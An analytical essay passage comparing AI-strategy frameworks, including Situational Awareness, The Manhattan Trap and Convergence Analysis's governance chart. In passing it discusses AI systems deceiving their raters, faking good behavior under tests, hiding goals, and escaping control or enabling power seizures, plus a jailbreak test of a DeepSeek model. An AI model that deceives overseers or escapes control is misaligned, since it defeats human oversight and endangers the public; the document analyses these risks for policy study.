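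Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a much longer list. Kyle Kilian and his colleagues, who were based at the National Intelligence University in the United States, chose 14 variables and called them dimensions. These include takeoff speed, timelines, the design of the AI system, race dynamics, the kind of organization that leads and the state of international governance. Four of the dimensions have four possible values and ten have three:

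*4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544 combinations*

If a planner spent one minute on each combination and never slept, the job would take almost 29 years.

Kilian and colleagues put the number of values at 47, but the factors in their calculation add up to 46. One extra value would add millions of combinations to the total. A fourth value in one of the three-value dimensions would raise it to 20,155,392, and a fifth value in one of the four-value dimensions would raise it to 18,895,680.

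### How morphological analysis removes combinations

General morphological analysis is a method for cutting such a list down. It relies on the fact that a combination is impossible if any two of its parts contradict each other, so the analyst can judge pairs of values instead of whole combinations. In the standard method, the analyst:

1. lists the dimensions and the possible values of each
2. compares every value with every value of the other dimensions
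3. strikes out the pairs that could not occur together
4. removes every combination that contains a struck pair
5. examines the combinations that remain and groups them into a few scenarios

This greatly reduces the work. Kilian and colleagues' dimensions give 981 pairs to judge, which would take a little over 16 hours at a minute each.

Three of the dimensions illustrate how the removal works. Takeoff can be slow, moderate, competitive or fast. The technology can be decentralized, multipolar (shared among several powers) or centralized. Race dynamics can take the form of cooperation, isolation, monopolization or an arms race. These options give 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations.

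Suppose the analyst decides that AI could not both take off fast and be decentralized. This removes four combinations, one for each kind of race dynamics. Suppose the analyst also decides that decentralized AI is incompatible with monopolization. Those two values appear together in four combinations, one for each kind of takeoff, but the one with a fast takeoff has already been removed, so the second decision removes three more and leaves 41.

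In the full model, each judgment removes far more combinations. Striking out the pair of fast takeoff and decentralized AI would remove one combination in twelve, or 1,259,712. This is efficient, but one mistaken judgment can delete more than a million possible futures, including the one that happens. Analysts should therefore strike out a pair only if it is contradictory, not if it merely seems unlikely.

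### What Kilian and colleagues did with the method

Kilian and colleagues surveyed people with knowledge of AI, AI safety or risk analysis instead of having a small group judge the pairs. Respondents rated how likely each value was and how much it would affect security and stability. The researchers received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact.

Respondents gave a fast takeoff the highest score for impact, 88 out of 100, followed by an arms race at 86. But they gave it only 45 for likelihood, compared with 55 for each of the two intermediate kinds of takeoff. They thought it more likely that several powers would share advanced AI (66) than that one group would hold it (38). For timelines, 20 to 40 years scored 66, over 40 years scored 43 and under 20 years scored 42.

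The researchers then paired the values and averaged their scores. They also studied the pairs as a network to see which values were closely connected. Finally, they used K-means clustering, which sorts items into groups with similar scores, and wrote a scenario for each group. Convergence Analysis lists the four scenarios as "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

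Kilian and colleagues clustered pairs of values rather than complete futures, so their procedure does not show that the four scenarios are the most important of 15 million futures. Their only example of an inconsistent pair is a value matched with itself, which is much weaker pruning than the standard method allows. The person running K-means also chooses how many groups it produces, and the researchers say the method can give anything from two to ten, so the data did not determine that there should be four scenarios.

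The averages also do not show whether two values could occur together, because respondents rated each value separately. Fast takeoff and decentralized AI have likelihood scores of 45 and 49, so the pair would get 47 even if every respondent thought the combination impossible. If the scores were probabilities and the two values were independent, the chance of both would be about 22 percent.

Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between the scores, some of them strong. For example, the scores for whatever accelerates AI and for international governance have a correlation of −0.9, so one tends to be low when the other is high. This doesn't establish that one condition causes the other, or that the two could not exist in the same world.

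The scenarios are also only as useful for prediction as the expert forecasts behind them, as Convergence Analysis points out. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge the poor record of past AI predictions and say they want to map plausible futures rather than predict one. A planner today would at least want to repeat the survey, since respondents in 2022 thought advanced general AI was about as likely to take more than 40 years as to arrive in under 20.

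### Linking the variables

Another way to handle a long list is to map how its items connect. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), by Clarke and colleagues, maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Convergence Analysis counts 26 parameters in the map, each with its own smaller parameters. Some affect the probability of an existential catastrophe directly, and others only through other parameters. The project also turned the map into software that can take probability estimates.

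With a map like this, the modeler doesn't have to list every combination. If all 26 parameters had just two values, there would be 67,108,864 combinations. But if each parameter depended directly on no more than three others, the modeler would need at most eight estimates per parameter, one for each combination of those three, or 208 in total. The software could then calculate the rest.

The map also lets a planner represent a policy as a change to one parameter, such as a higher chance that developers notice a dangerous system, and see how much the probability of catastrophe falls. Neither Dafoe's questions nor Kilian and colleagues' scenarios allow this.

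However, if the modelers leave out a link between variables or draw one the wrong way, every estimate that depends on it will be wrong, and the precise final number may hide the mistake. Convergence Analysis therefore calls the method relatively fragile and doubts that a simple diagram of causes can capture something so complex and unprecedented. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the project's introduction to its work, describes its own model as preliminary. A single measure of success can also mislead. The strategy that most reduces the risk from AI might give up benefits that people care about, or leave them more exposed to other dangers that AI could have helped with.

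Maas's 2023 literature review, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), covers much more material but makes no calculations. It sorts parameters into three groups. The technical parameters include ten possible routes to advanced AI, from scaling up current methods to simulating a brain, and many ways of estimating timelines. The deployment parameters include the size and location of the research workforce and the supply chain for chips. The governance parameters include the laws that already apply to AI and how far people trust its developers, which is close to public consent.

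Maas lists these parameters separately from the actors who could respond, the levers they hold and the policies that others have proposed, but he does not match parameter values to specific policies. He observes that the literature describing the problem is better organized than the literature with concrete proposals. He estimates that his review covers at best about 70 percent of the work on many of its topics.

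### Why few strategies have come out of the lists

The lists differ in both coverage and method. The table grades Dafoe's agenda and shows which of Kilian and colleagues' 14 dimensions comes closest to each variable in the checklist.

| Variable | Dafoe | Kilian and colleagues' closest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Mentioned | None |
| Takeoff speed | Axis | Technological transition |
| Offense–defense balance | Axis | None |
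| Timelines | Axis | Timeline |
| Alignment difficulty | Axis | AI safety; technical safety risk |
| Number of near-peer developers | Mentioned | Diffusion |
| Ease of copying or theft | Mentioned | None |
| Verification capacity | Axis | None |
| The rival's intentions | Axis, as trust | Race dynamics |
| The leader's trustworthiness | Mentioned | None |
| Warning shots | Mentioned | None |
| Public consent | Mentioned, as public opinion | None |
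| Government control over developers | Mentioned | Actors |
| Allies and third countries | Mentioned | Region, in part |
| Capital and energy | Mentioned, mainly as computing power | Accelerant, in part |
| Economic disruption | Mentioned | None |
| Political will | Axis, as interest in a deal | None |
| AI systems as actors | Mentioned, as a hazard | Technical safety risk, in part |

Counting seven axes for Dafoe is generous, because he spends only a sentence or two on most of them. Kilian and colleagues' dimensions generate 15 million combinations, but half of the checklist has no counterpart among them. The missing half includes lead size and the offense–defense balance, which authors often rely on when they argue about whether to race or cooperate.

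Covering more variables still would not produce a strategy, because someone has to say which action works best under which conditions. The 14 dimensions describe possible worlds but include no actions to compare. A planner who tested just four strategies in every combination of conditions would have more than 60 million results to judge, and would also have to decide what counts as success.

The values are also often too coarse for this work. "Centralized" AI could mean a lead of three months or three years, and Bostrom's calculations show that this difference can determine whether the leader dominates the world. A strategist needs to know roughly where the threshold lies. Dafoe's cost ranges for safety help, but few of the other variables in these lists have numbers.

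Some lists also mix circumstances with choices. Kilian and colleagues include technical safety methods, corporate standards and international governance among their dimensions, and note that policy can influence these directly. Strong international governance is partly the result of a successful strategy, so it makes little sense to treat it only as a condition under which to choose one.

Hua and Belfield came closest to practical advice because they asked about one policy in one jurisdiction. They needed only five variables to describe the conditions under which competition law would work well. Someone advising a government on its whole approach to AI can't narrow the question that far, but can still use a long list of variables to check a short one. The adviser would build a strategy on the few variables that seem most important, then ask whether any plausible value of the others would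 reverse the advice. If so, that variable belongs in the framework. Barnett and Scher's appendix does part of this by identifying which assumptions would change the plan if they proved wrong.

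## Situational Awareness and other national-security race essays

Writers who urge America to win an AI race vary far fewer conditions than those who list many strategic variables, and they give definite advice. The best-known example is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superhuman AI. By the time the 165-page series came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial stake in his forecasts.

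### The argument in six premises

1. AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. The computing power used in training grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms add roughly as much again. In four years, AI went from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4). Aschenbrenner expects a second jump of that size by 2027 if these trends continue and chatbots develop into agents.
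2. AGI will then automate AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He concedes that they would compete for computing power to run experiments, but still expects a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and superintelligence by 2030.
3. Superintelligence will be militarily decisive, even against a nuclear power. His comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 soldiers and killed 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create a similar gap, because it would let the leader find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers.
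4. China can catch up by building and stealing. In a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American algorithmic secrets could be worth a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, but in *Lock Down the Labs* he predicts that American laboratories will leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.
5. Only a government project can keep the secrets and put superintelligence under a legitimate chain of command. He expects one by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site.
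6. A long lead buys time for safety, and a short one doesn't.

*Situational Awareness* concludes that the United States should secure its laboratories immediately and be the first to reach superintelligence. It argues that a lead would give the country military superiority and time to proceed cautiously.

### How the figures have held up

His forecast for electricity was accurate for 2026 but looks too high for 2028. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the largest data center of June 2026 at 0.95 gigawatts, but the largest it lists for 2028 has only 2.3. Even if the capacity of the largest data center keeps doubling every ten months, as it has since mid-2024, it will be about 5 gigawatts in mid-2028. Computing power may come closer to his forecast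 than electricity, because he assumed that the energy efficiency of chips would improve little.

China has done better at models and worse at hardware than Aschenbrenner expected. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as second-tier at best and thought China might outbuild America. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead. It also cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The largest Chinese data center in Epoch AI's records for the end of 2025 had 221 megawatts of power, about a third as much as the largest American one.

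The 12 to 24 months Aschenbrenner gave the laboratories ran out in June 2026. Anthropic attributes China's strong position to talent, smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts and train their own models on an American model's answers. Guarding the weights does not stop distillation, since the attacker uses the same service that paying customers use. Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic secrets can be protected because only a few dozen people need to know the details of each one. In a report on protecting such secrets, RAND finds them far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

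The government project that *Situational Awareness* predicts had not appeared by May 2026, when Anthropic was still describing a contest among private companies, but the predicted date has not passed. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts the essay's premises about scaling and AI's military importance but disputes that a government takeover follows from them.

His timeline has held up better than the main technical objections to it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models could not reason and failed at simple code changes. But in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Mythos Preview, that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

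### What Aschenbrenner holds fixed

Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend, and allows that they might stifle AI with regulation, or behave responsibly if they won. But he plans only for an all-out Chinese effort. Webster (2025) gave evidence against this assumption in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, observing that China was building fewer AI data centers than the United States, that many of China's reportedly stood unused, and that Chinese officials cared more about adoption than about AGI. If China is not racing, an American crash project could give it a reason to start racing.

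Aschenbrenner also assumes the leader's good faith. He wants the government in charge "regardless of the Administration", and relies on the Constitution, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain it. Yet in *The Free World Must Prevail* he warns that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers would never have to fear a coup. An American president with the same soldiers would not need the generals' cooperation either. Aschenbrenner asks how checks and balances would work inside the project and says hardly anyone has tried to find out, but he recommends the project without an answer.

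*Situational Awareness* predicts that rivals will try to sabotage each other's clusters, but it treats this as one more problem for the project to handle, not as a reason to reconsider the race.

Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that understands AI well enough to fear it will also understand what winning would bring. Once an American victory is certain, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits. But China would then have to trust a promise that the United States could break with few consequences. Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defenses, even though the Soviet Union could still have retaliated if Reagan broke his word. The moment when American victory becomes clear is also China's last chance to prevent it by force. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and hopes the offer will be attractive enough to avert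 an attack.

### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's paper

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, kept the core of this strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wants a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that he also wants the coalition to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy.

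Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, pays more attention to abuses of power. One of the five risks to civilization he lists is misuse by large actors, which could end in worldwide totalitarianism. His remedies are export controls on chips and legal limits on AI-powered surveillance. Export controls are aimed at a rival, but surveillance laws would mostly restrain the democracies themselves, because they only work on a government that obeys its own courts. Quartz reports that Amodei also has a broader worry that the prize is too large for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. That would include his own company. He also warns of labor upheaval and concentrated wealth, which Aschenbrenner barely discusses.

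Limits on surveillance protect citizens from being watched, but they would not stop a small group that controlled a superintelligence from seizing power and ignoring the law.

Anthropic's 2026 paper, a company publication rather than an Amodei essay, focuses mostly on the foreign rival again. It contrasts two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead because Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation. In the other, China is a few months behind and adopts AI faster. The company cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

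Anthropic does not ask for a merged national project, and it rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks these go best when America is far ahead. It argues that a close contest would make companies on both sides less careful, and that Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions. In an American government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it would gain commercially from the restrictions it recommends. It also assumes that AI from democracies will protect civil liberties, which Amodei's proposed laws on surveillance are meant to ensure.

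### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford accept the race advocates' assumptions and argue that these make a race self-defeating. They assume that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and put survival first. They describe three dangers that a racing state would have to overcome.

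War comes first. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence, and may attack its data centers or chip factories before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid this:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing and America has no need to.
- America hides its progress, which is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centers.
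- The rival thinks it can still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

Espionage presents a similar dilemma. If spies can copy the project's work, the project loses its lead, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

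The second danger is loss of control, because a machine that can defeat every army can also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a military advantage this large probably requires a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. A sudden leap also gives developers the least time to check that their control methods still work.

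The third danger is that, even if the AI stays under control, the people who control it could use it to seize power. A few officials or executives would have the same advantage over their own country that the country has over others, which would make a coup much easier. Racing increases this danger because it requires speed and secrecy, which leave the public and its representatives little say.

### Is it a trust dilemma?

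Many people think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the three dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with payoffs. One state's share of them is:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
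| State races | 2 | 1 |

(In their printed table the rival's payoff has to come first for the numbers to match the text.)

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even very imperfect verification could make cooperation possible.

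This result depends on valuing racing alone at 2, and Aschenbrenner would put it much higher. Suppose a safe victory is worth 15, a failed one is worth nothing, and the racer has an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three dangers. Its chance of getting past all three is 51 percent, so racing alone is worth 7.7, and restraint is better if *p* is above about 30 percent. If the chance for each danger is 90 percent, racing alone is worth 10.9. The state then does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

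Katzke and Futerman give an example that also favors racing. The United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. They accept that a government concerned with survival would race. But the example leaves out war and domestic takeover. If these add an independent 10 percent risk, the total risk from racing is 19 percent and the two options are nearly equal. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent would then make restraint clearly better.

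Katzke and Futerman show that a race endangers the country that races, and that anyone advocating a race must weigh the danger of winning as well as losing. They mostly do not estimate the probabilities that determine whether restraint is safer. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium.

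### The race advocates' answer

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a fast takeoff would make it too tempting to cheat on a treaty. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project is easier to police than AI in general, because inspectors can tell it apart from civilian work and the economy does not yet depend on it. Their answer was more convincing in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the users of the largest data center in 2026 include Anthropic and Cursor, which sells coding tools, so a state could hide a forbidden project among commercial work. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that policing would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

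Race advocates can also reply that a long lead reduces the danger of losing control, since the leader has time to stop and test. Katzke and Futerman answer that a long lead gives the rival more reason to attack. Extending a lead from two months to two years could therefore make an accident less likely but a war more likely, so the best length depends on whether the rival would really use force. Aschenbrenner doesn't compare the case where it would with the case where it wouldn't. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes him for being pessimistic about cooperation but optimistic about avoiding nuclear war, and for giving too little thought to a pause.

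Neither side shows that the dangers are the same for both countries. Webster reports that the Communist Party sees AGI as potentially destabilizing, especially if it creates rival centers of power. China's leaders may therefore fear a domestic takeover as much as Americans do, even though they have no liberal democracy to lose.

Countries also have options other than a race or a treaty. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and chip controls could serve that purpose. But the controls may not reassure Beijing, because the companies that benefit from them are openly trying to build transformative AI.

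### Later dates and slow adoption

Kannegieter's policy argument is still relevant, though his technical doubts are out of date. He argues that even a decade's delay would change which policies to recommend, because governments would have time to build trust and researchers could advance safety. Measures such as nationalizing laboratories or excluding foreign researchers might then do more harm than good.

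Webster makes the same point about the speed of adoption. He divides commentators into three camps and gives each its own strategy:

- "Sprinters", among whom he counts Amodei, expect AGI soon. If they are right, America should put AI ahead of every other long-term security investment, perhaps even scrapping a new fighter jet or submarine.
- "Marathoners" expect AI to spread unevenly, one industry at a time. If they are right, America should concentrate on using models well, with smaller data centers near customers, better batteries, and partners such as India.
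- "Skeptics" think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. If they are right, America should avoid overbuilding and buy more ships and conventional weapons.

He recommends the marathon for now because it is the easiest strategy to adjust. He rejected the sprint because AGI looked unlikely in the near term, a view that was easier to hold in August 2025 than it is now. But slow adoption could matter even if AGI comes early. Katzke and Futerman note that a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it. In that case, a lead of a few months at the frontier would not be decisive, and the military premise of the race would be false.

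Anthropic partly accepts this. It counts adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate fronts, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. But it still ranks having the most capable model first, and claims that a government can field a new military capability in weeks.

### Grades

| Variable | Aschenbrenner | Anthropic | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
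| Lead size | Axis | Axis | Axis |
| Takeoff speed | Fixed: fast | Fixed: accelerating | Fixed: a sudden leap |
| Offense–defense balance | Fixed: attack gets cheaper | Mentioned | Fixed: nuclear deterrence fails |
| Timelines | Fixed: AGI by about 2027 | Fixed: 2028 | Mentioned |
| Alignment difficulty | Fixed: solvable with time | Absent | Fixed: control may fail |
| Number of near-peer developers | Fixed: one serious rival | Fixed: one rival country | Fixed: two states |
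| Ease of copying or theft | Axis | Axis | Axis |
| Verification capacity | Fixed: cheats can hide | Absent | Axis |
| The rival's intentions | Fixed: China will race | Fixed: China seeks the lead | Fixed: survival first |
| The leader's trustworthiness | Fixed: institutions hold | Fixed: democracies are safer | Fixed: victory corrupts |
| Warning shots | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Public consent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
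| Government control over developers | Axis | Mentioned | Fixed: a state project |
| Allies and third countries | Fixed: allies join | Axis, as global adoption | Mentioned |
| Capital and energy | Fixed: America can find both | Axis, through chips | Fixed: large, visible data centers |
| Economic disruption | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
| Political will | Fixed: Washington wakes up | Axis | Mentioned |
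| AI systems as actors | Mentioned, as a hazard | Absent | Mentioned, as a hazard |

Government control counts as a variable for Aschenbrenner because he compares a private race with a state-run one, although he considers the state-run race inevitable. Amodei's essays have no column in the table, but they would differ most from Aschenbrenner's on the leader's trustworthiness, which Amodei thinks laws have to secure.

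Katzke and Futerman give the opposite advice from Aschenbrenner, though they hold many of the same variables fixed. They differ most on verification and on whether the leader can be trusted. Aschenbrenner treats verification as hopeless, while Katzke and Futerman treat it as a matter of degree. Each side assumes a different answer about the leader's trustworthiness. A government choosing between them would need to know how quickly inspectors could detect a secret project, and what would restrain its own officials if its project succeeded.

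## Convergence Analysis's comparison of three global strategies

Aschenbrenner recommends a race, while Katzke and Futerman recommend restraint. In the same year, Katzke also co-wrote a paper for Convergence Analysis on when each kind of strategy would be best. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies for handling transformative AI, which it defines as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The paper is mainly for people who want to influence Western governments and the leading laboratories.

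### The three strategies

Under Cooperative Development, several developers build advanced AI under national and international rules meant to keep the trustworthy ones ahead. The trustworthy developers use their lead to build and spread defenses, such as faster vaccine development, better cybersecurity and tools for checking whether an AI system is aligned. The strategy assumes that dangerous abilities will eventually reach many people, so the defenses have to be in place before then. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would leave most of this work to private developers, while others want governments closely involved. The strategy may be too weak if attack stays far ahead of defense.

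Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a small group of allies takes control of its AI laboratories, formally or in effect, and tries to build aligned AI first. *Situational Awareness* proposes a strategy of this kind. A single project can change course quickly and do as much safety research as it chooses. But if it fails or someone corrupts it, nobody else can correct the problem, and the project may provoke a war before it finishes.

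Under a Global Moratorium, countries agree to stop developing AI above some level of capability, and enforce the halt by limiting the computing power used in training and controlling the sale of chips. The halt is meant to be temporary, and *A Narrow Path*, a proposal that Martin and colleagues cite, suggests 20 years. A moratorium would delay the benefits of AI and need more international monitoring than any earlier agreement.

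Real proposals don't always fit one category. Martin and colleagues list Anthropic as a supporter of Cooperative Development, but in its 2026 paper Anthropic calls for a long American lead, which is closer to Strategic Advantage, though without that strategy's national project.

Convergence Analysis argued in an earlier post that a good plan is probably a set of conditionals, with different strategies for different scenarios. The 2024 paper presents such a set as a chart.

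### Reading the chart

One axis is the time until transformative AI arrives. Martin and colleagues call under 5 years short, 5 to 20 years medium and over 20 years long. The other axis is alignment difficulty, on a ten-level scale that *How Difficult Is AI Alignment?*, an article by Martin from the same year, explains in detail:

- At levels 1 to 3, current methods are enough if developers apply them carefully. The main one is training a model on people's ratings of its answers.
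- At levels 4 to 7, AI systems may learn to deceive the people who rate them, so developers need methods that are still experimental, such as inspecting a model's internal workings.
- At levels 8 to 10, developers need fundamentally new ideas, or alignment is impossible.

The chart is a heat map, with gradual boundaries. Together with the explanation in the text, it gives roughly these preferences:

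| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if AI is only two or three years away | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage around levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative Development |
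| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, most clearly under 10 years | Cooperative Development |

If alignment is easy and powerful AI is less than five years away, the winner of a race can probably control what it builds. The larger danger is that malicious people get powerful AI before society has defenses against it. There is also little time to negotiate, so a single project that keeps the technology to itself looks better than cooperation. If powerful AI is 20 years away, the same project would be a mistake, because it would start an arms race long before anyone could win it.

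The paper calls further progress a "suicide race" if alignment is very hard and AI is close. In that case, any AI would pursue its own goals no matter who built it, so only a moratorium would help.

Martin and colleagues write that Strategic Advantage is favored when alignment is easy, but becomes more attractive when alignment is moderately hard. Both can be true because the chart ranks the strategies against each other. As alignment gets harder, a national project becomes more dangerous, but cooperation may lose value faster. Inspectors who rely on ordinary tests may miss an AI that fakes good behavior, whereas a central project can impose stricter methods on its own staff. Around level 8, those stricter methods also fail, and the central project loses its advantage.

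The cell for hard alignment with a long timeline is the least convincing. Martin and colleagues prefer cooperation there because decades of research might produce a safer kind of AI, and because campaigning for a moratorium too early would waste political capital. This is reasonable at level 8, but at level 10, where alignment may be impossible, more research would not help, and cooperation is only a way to wait until a moratorium becomes necessary.

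Under recent forecasts, the world would fall in the left-hand column. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It may come before AI can do every remote job, but a planner who accepts the forecast should probably look at the cells where Cooperative Development does worst.

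### Takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance

Martin and colleagues discuss these two variables but don't give them axes, because they expect both to correlate with the two variables already in the chart. Leaving them out keeps the chart readable, since adding both with only two values each would turn the nine cells above into 36. But the chart can't represent a world in which the expected correlations don't hold.

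Convergence Analysis expects a longer timeline to bring a slower takeoff, reasoning that AI would then have to advance more gradually from its present level. This is almost true by definition if "takeoff" means the whole period in which AI goes from automating hardly any of the economy to automating all of it. But Convergence Analysis also defines takeoff as the transition from subhuman AI to superintelligence, which could be short even if it starts late.

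If transformative AI is 25 years away because researchers lack one important idea, and chips keep getting cheaper in the meantime, whoever finds the idea can immediately run it on a huge stock of computers, and the takeoff could last only weeks. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the overhang may well be smaller now than it will be later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) to conclude that shorter timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. This is disputed, since companies still have room to expand their use of computing power, so the overhang might be large even on a very short timeline.

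For a date 25 years away, the chart favors Cooperative Development at every level of difficulty. But the paper's text describes cooperation as more dangerous in a fast takeoff, and Strategic Advantage as better suited to one. Someone who expected a fast takeoff would want a secure lead, or a moratorium ready to impose, well before year 25. Conversely, if AI matched remote workers in three years but took another ten to become superintelligent, the chart would favor a race or a moratorium, even though countries would have a decade to cooperate.

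Martin and colleagues also link hard alignment to an advantage for attackers. If alignment is hard, developers struggle to build AI that defends people reliably, and there are more uncontrolled systems to defend against. But easy alignment doesn't guarantee a strong defense, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants will also obey a terrorist. *Intent Alignment Without Moral Alignment* argues that a world with several perfectly obedient powerful AIs seems no less dangerous than a world with one.

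If alignment is at level 2, the timeline is 15 years, and engineered pathogens spread faster than anyone can make vaccines, the chart favors cooperation, which relies on defenses that would not work in this case. According to the text, an advantage for attackers strengthens the case for Strategic Advantage, and a lasting one strengthens the case for a moratorium. The correct advice therefore depends on the offense–defense balance, which the chart folds into another variable. In a reply to a reader of the article on alignment difficulty, Martin treated the two variables as separate and called the offense–defense balance of the next technologies "maybe the most important overall" and extremely difficult to predict.

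The third correlation is between short timelines and an advantage for attackers. A single attacker can use a new technology as soon as it works, while a defense may need millions of people and firms to adopt it. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and water systems with old software, but weaker for products that one company can update everywhere, such as the Firefox browser. If most important targets were like Firefox, cooperation could remain the better choice even with easy alignment and a timeline under five years, where the chart favors a national project. A long timeline may also not help defenders if nobody knows how to stop the attack.

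Despite these counterexamples, the correlations could still hold on average, and a planner with no other information might do well to rely on them. A planner who has direct evidence about pathogens or spare computing power should use it, but the chart has no place for it. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier Convergence Analysis post, lists takeoff, timelines and alignment difficulty as separate parameters.

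### What the chart holds still

Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle, but rank Cooperative Development as the easiest to get adopted, followed by Strategic Advantage and then a moratorium. By 2024, governments had set up AI safety institutes and held international summits, which fit the cooperative strategy. They had also begun to subsidize domestic chip production and expand military AI, but had not nationalized any laboratory. Proposals for a moratorium had made little progress in any legislature.

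The chart doesn't take this ranking into account, and the omission matters most in the cell with hard alignment and a short timeline. A moratorium is most valuable there, but countries also have the least time to agree on one and build a system to verify it. One reader of the paper considered a moratorium nearly impossible, arguing that better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous AI on personal computers. The reader estimated that stopping large training runs would gain one or two years at best. Another replied that controlling computing power would be the same kind of problem as controlling the ingredients of illegal drugs, though harder. The first reader answered that drug controls let some ingredients through, and that a single failure of this kind could be fatal with AI.

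The chart also assumes that China and other major powers might engage in good faith, although Martin and colleagues expect competition by default. If China did not, they write, attempting cooperation could erode the Western lead and help a reckless or authoritarian rival. In another online discussion, Martin warned against judging how dangerous a race would be by how hostile the rival is. These are "two unrelated variables", but people who fear a race tend to play down the threat from authoritarian states, and people who fear those states tend to expect alignment to be easy. Martin took both dangers seriously and, on the evidence at the time, opposed an aggressive race against China.

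Another assumption is that countries could coordinate to slow AI down, especially after strong evidence or a warning shot. This may be too optimistic if alignment is at the difficult end of the scale, where a system that hides its goals might cause no visible accident until it is too late to respond. *How Difficult Is AI Alignment?* adds that checking alignment takes far more resources at higher levels, where even long and realistic simulations may give a false sense of security. Warnings might therefore be least likely when alignment is hardest and they are most needed.

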